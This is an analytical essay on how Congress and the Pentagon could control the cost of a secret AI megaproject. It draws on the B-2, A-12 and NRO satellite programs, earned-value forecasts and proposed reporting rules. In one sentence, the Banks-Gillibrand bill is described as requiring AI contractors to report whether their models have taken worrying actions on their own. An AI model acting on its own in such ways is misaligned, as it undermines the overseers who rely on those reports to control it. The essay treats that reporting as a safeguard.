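The Energy Department runs a more open program, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The department says the program combines its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that the department has awarded $320 million for the program and offered another $294 million, mostly from its ordinary budget. The White House requested $1.2 billion for 2027 to support seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. Anyone checking a secret project could compare the prices it paid for similar equipment with what these machines cost.

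In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect it from China. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, tentatively opposed merging Western efforts into one project, mainly because they worried it would concentrate too much power in a few hands.

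The debate over a secret AI megaproject has focused mostly on whether it would make the country safer, and much less on whether anyone could control its cost. Collier, who drew lessons for AI from the B-2, thought the tension between secrecy and accountability was "less about cost than the morality of AI-enabled targeting". That may be true of Maven, but that view is harder to defend for a building program whose first year would cost more than the whole B-2 fleet.

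### Why the same failures could recur

Like the NRO in 1999, the Pentagon has few companies to choose from. Emil Michael, its technology chief, admitted in September that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Eight companies have classified agreements, but they would not all compete for the same job. Nvidia mainly sells chips, for example, and Oracle mainly rents out computing power. If the government wanted a company to build a model better than any existing one, it might have three or four serious candidates, and a dispute could remove one of them. The government might then accept a low bid from a company without enough experience, as it did with Boeing's satellites.

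So far, switching suppliers has been easier for AI than for satellites. Michael said the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified systems off Anthropic's models roughly seven months after the two sides split. He was defending his own department's decision, however, and *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Even so, the NRO could not have replaced Boeing's half-built satellites in seven months. AI's advantage would shrink if the government paid one company to build something new, because a rival could not easily take over the unfinished work.

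An ambitious AI project would also rely on unproven technology. Engineers know how to build data centres, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The Pentagon plans to build several secure sites at once, so a design fault in the first would probably appear in all of them. Lockheed avoided this risk on the F-117 by building cheap demonstrators first.

Competition with China would give managers a reason to continue at every review. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $500 million for "Pace Setting Projects" to demonstrate how fast it thinks it must move to stay ahead of its adversaries. Competition may well be a good reason to continue. Eisenhower had good reason to persist with Corona through many failures, because he needed pictures of the Soviet Union. But the officials who kept paying for Boeing's satellites also thought they had no alternative, which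 made them too willing to believe that the next budget would be enough.

The developers of a secret AI megaproject would know far more about their progress than anyone checking it. They would judge how much of the work was complete and choose which results to show. On the A-12, two partners with equal shares in one contract gave their shareholders contradictory accounts of its losses. An AI company hoping for a larger contract would have a similar reason to be optimistic about its progress.

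Secrecy might also slow AI research more than it slowed work on aircraft. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes what it would take to protect a "Manhattan Project for AI" from the best foreign spies. The project would need to cut its computers off from outside networks and put its staff through background checks that can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and many might never get clearance. Lockheed could have workers make simple parts while they waited for clearance, but AI researchers have less to do without access to the model.

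Sella Nevo, lead author of a study by the research organisation RAND on protecting AI models, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the strictest rules need apply only to the small groups who handle a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If so, the delay would be much smaller, and more auditors could read most of the project's cost data, which would stay outside the tightest compartments.

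### Why an AI project might be easier to check

A large data centre is harder to hide than a stealth aircraft, which fits in a closed hangar. A data centre can use as much electricity as a city and needs land, power lines and cooling equipment, so neighbours, power companies and commercial satellites can all see it. If a site was due to open in March and has no roof in June, outsiders will know the project is late. The Manhattan Project kept Los Alamos off maps while employing almost 129,000 people at its peak, but there were no satellites at the time.

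Outsiders would learn much less about what was inside. A photograph does not show what the chips cost, whether they work or what model they are training. The government could also rent part of a commercial data centre, where its secret work would look the same as everyone else's. Outsiders could therefore check for construction delays much more easily than they could judge the price or the research.

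Private investors have also paid for most AI development. If a company spends its own money on a model that disappoints, taxpayers lose nothing, and the Pentagon could lose at most $800 million on its four contracts from 2025. The $46 billion request would expose taxpayers to larger losses, because the government would own most of what it paid for. Private funding doesn't guarantee that taxpayers are protected, though. The A-12's builders asked the Navy to change the contract when their share of the overrun grew too large.

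Publicly traded companies must also disclose losses that matter to investors, which is how Les Aspin learned that something was wrong with the A-12. This check might work less well for AI. General Dynamics had to report a loss of $450 million because it was large for the company, but the same loss might be too small to matter to the shareholders of Google or Microsoft. And if the government agreed to reimburse all of a contractor's costs, the contractor would have no loss to report from an overrun.

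The best reason for optimism is that testers can measure an AI model's abilities while developers are still working on it. An AI project could produce a small model in its first year, and testers could give it problems that its developers had never seen. In this respect the project would resemble Corona more than the A-12, which never flew. Testing works only if the testers have access and the developers do not choose the questions. Even then, it does not show whether the model was worth its price.

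### A $40 billion program after 18 months

Suppose the government starts a four-year AI program with a budget of $40 billion, and plans to do the same amount of work each month. After 18 months it should have finished $15 billion worth of work. It has finished $11 billion worth and spent $16 billion. Each dollar has bought about 69 cents' worth of planned work, and if that continues, the estimate at completion in billions of dollars is:

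40 ÷ (11/16) = 58.2

A hopeful manager would forecast a total cost of $45 billion, assuming that the remaining $29 billion of work stays on budget. The more pessimistic formula, which also counts the delay, gives about $74 billion. At its current pace, the program would take about five and a half years instead of four.

The program has spent $16 billion against a planned $15 billion, so someone who sees only the spending would think it was just 7 percent over budget. It is heading for an overrun of 45 percent, which becomes visible only when someone compares the spending with the work done.

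The secrecy rules determine who can make that comparison.

| Who could see the $58 billion estimate? | Open program | Special access program | Waived program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office and contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon cost analysts | Yes, as routine | Only those read in | Only those read in |
| Members of Congress | Any member, through Pentagon reports | Members of the defence committees | The chair and senior minority member of each defence committee |
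| Congressional staff | Any committee aide | At least two aides on each committee | The staff directors |
| GAO | Yes, and it can start its own review | Only for a specific task | Only for a specific task |
| Public | Usually, though later | No | No |

If the Pentagon managed the open version as a major weapon program, a 45 percent increase would far exceed the Nunn-McCurdy law's threshold. But the Pentagon might not manage data centres that way. The law would then not apply, and legislators would have to notice the problem themselves.

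If the project were a special access program, members of the defence committees would be entitled to see the estimate. But the yearly reporting requirement appears to have lapsed, so it is unclear whether anyone would have to send it to them. For the same reason, the few leaders who oversee a waived program might have to rely on asking good questions.

Delay would be expensive because the program is spending about $890 million a month. Christle's office got access to the A-12's cost reports 26 months after the Navy chose its builders. If independent analysts had to wait that long here, the program would spend another $7 billion before they saw a figure that was already available at 18 months. About $5 billion of that would buy planned work, which would be worthwhile only if the program was worth finishing.

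### Separating data centres from experiments

Researchers can object that this calculation measures research as if it were construction, where pouring half the concrete completes half of that job. A researcher who has run half of the planned experiments may have learned nothing useful, or may have found a method that makes the other half unnecessary. Holding research to a schedule could also do harm if managers chose safe experiments because those were easier to finish on time.

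The objection is right about experiments, but most of the money might go to buildings and chips. Suppose $30 billion of the budget is for data centres and $10 billion is for research. After 18 months, the program has finished $9 billion worth of data centres for $11 billion. It has also spent $5 billion on research and claimed credit for $2 billion worth of results. The forecast for the data centres is:

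30 ÷ (9/11) = 36.7

This figure is fairly reliable, because an inspector can count the buildings and chips. The same formula gives $25 billion for the research, but that estimate is of little use, because nobody knows whether spending more would produce the missing results. The government could instead hold research to its $10 billion, for a total of about $47 billion, and accept that the money might run out before the project reaches its goal.

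The $58 billion estimate could also hide a much worse construction problem. If the program had finished only $7 billion worth of data centres for its $11 billion, and $4 billion worth of research for its $5 billion, the combined totals would be the same. But the data centres would be on course to cost $47 billion, $17 billion over their budget. A manager who blamed the overrun on the uncertainty of research would be wrong, and only separate accounts for construction and research would reveal the mistake.

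Research needs a different check. Before the program starts, officials could set a score that a small model must reach on an independent test before they release money for a larger one. Researchers could still choose their experiments, but they couldn't spend the whole budget on a method that shows no sign of working. The test would have to measure something the government needs, because developers will aim for whatever score releases the money. Officials would also have to be willing to stop the program if it failed the test, unlike the A-12's managers, who were unwilling to stop theirs.

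An AI project could fail because its models performed worse than expected, even if construction stayed on budget. It could also finish its research without having the facilities to run the resulting models. Construction and research depend on each other, so managers should avoid buying all the chips before early experiments show how many they need. Waiting would probably also get them better chips.

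### Which safeguards would help

The bill in Congress that comes closest to supervising military AI contractors is about security, not cost. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in 2026. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, they would have to report who has access to their models' weights and whether the models have taken worrying actions on their own. They would also have to report incidents such as the theft of a model within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

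Congress could apply the same method to costs by requiring a company to certify its cost forecast every 90 days. Executives would then find it harder to withhold a pessimistic forecast while submitting an optimistic one, as McDonnell Douglas did in 1990.

#### Cost analysts with access from the start

The A-12 is the best evidence for giving independent cost analysts access to a secret program before its main contract is signed, because Christle's office saw the trouble within a day of getting access.

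This safeguard adds little risk of leaks and little delay. A team of perhaps ten people could check several programs, and most of its members would not need to know how a model works. The contractor would already be producing the reports. Background checks are slow, but the Pentagon could keep a permanent team of cleared analysts instead of clearing new ones for each program.

Access alone would not have saved Boeing's satellites. The NRO had a realistic estimate, but officials accepted Boeing's lower price anyway. They might have hesitated if they had been required to send the committees both estimates and a written explanation of why they preferred the lower one. Senate appropriators have asked for an independent cost estimate of Golden Dome, and legislators could use that request as a model for AI infrastructure. The Banks-Gillibrand bill does not appear to address cost estimates.

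#### Itemised requests

A budget request that listed buildings, chips, electricity, research and staff separately would show which part of an AI program was going wrong. It would also help with the problem Aftergood described at the NRO, whose base budget received little scrutiny. It would have helped less with the A-12, because the trouble was inside one contract that officials already knew about.

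The $46 billion paragraph includes neither chip purchases nor construction costs. A rival that knew how many chips the program had bought, and of what type, could estimate how large a model the program could train. The Pentagon could put those numbers in a classified annex and publish the construction costs, since the buildings will be visible anyway.

Itemising a budget can slow a program down, because managers may need permission to move money between items. This matters more for AI than for satellites. Michael said that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week", so a plan written a year in advance will contain mistakes. A few broad items would be safer than hundreds of narrow ones. Managers can also tell a committee about a saving and ask to use it elsewhere, as the NRO did with GAMBIT in 1977, although that worked because the sums were small and the managers were candid.

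The House's 2027 defence bill has a limited version of this safeguard. It requires scrutiny of data centres that the Pentagon proposes for military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The requirement presumably would not cover computing power that the Pentagon rents elsewhere.

#### Limits on carried-over money

Congress responded to the NRO's hidden surplus by letting the agency keep only enough money for one month's work. The same rule would suit an AI program badly. The hypothetical program spends $10 billion a year on average, so it could carry over about $830 million. If a $3 billion delivery of chips arrived a few weeks late, the program would break the limit even though it still needed all the money. Managers might rush to spend the money before the year ended and buy the wrong chips. Kaminski thought Congress had gone too far even with the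 NRO.

A better rule would be the one House investigators suggested for the NRO in 1977. The program would report its balance just before the committees decided on the next budget, and explain which bills the money was for. Congress could then take back any money the program could not explain. The rule would barely slow the program, and it would weaken secrecy only slightly because it would reveal one number to people who already have access.

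Reconciliation does the opposite by providing a large sum in advance. Congress used it in 2025 to give the Pentagon roughly $150 billion, and almost a year later the department had committed only half, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Although the uncommitted half was about twenty times the NRO's surplus, Congress knew about it. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports a different complaint, that the Pentagon had used up in one year money meant to last a decade. Both complaints may be fair, since officials can plan to spend the whole sum in one year and then take longer to sign the contracts.

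Senate appropriators have not proposed a limit on carried-over AI money. But they would move nearly $69 billion into the ordinary budget, so officials would have to request more money each year for the programs that receive it. This would not apply to most of the AI infrastructure request.

#### Published totals

The Pentagon published the B-2's price in 1986 without any obvious harm to the aircraft. It has also published the total for its AI infrastructure and the $2.4 billion for AI projects whose details are secret. These figures have not helped an enemy, which weakens the argument that publishing a total would.

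An annual total is a weak safeguard unless the public can also see the forecast for the whole program. In the invented case, the published spending would be $16 billion against a plan of $15 billion, and most readers would conclude that the program was in good shape. They would learn much more from the $58 billion forecast. But a rival would also learn that the project was late, and might try harder as a result. The rival could already see much of this from the state of the buildings, but could not see a delay in research.

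Publishing a separate figure for a program whose existence is secret would reveal the program. The Pentagon could instead publish a combined forecast for all its secret AI programs and compare it with the previous year's. Trouble in a large program would still change the total. Congress would have to forbid altering the forecast in the ways Statement 56 allows for financial statements.

Publishing a forecast takes almost no time. The debate that follows might delay a program, but it doesn't have to, judging by the B-2, whose planned fleet stayed the same size for almost four years after its price became public. The closest requirement in current law is that Golden Dome have its own budget volume from 2028, with public reports. Congress has not yet required the same for AI infrastructure, but it could do so before the Pentagon signs most of the contracts.
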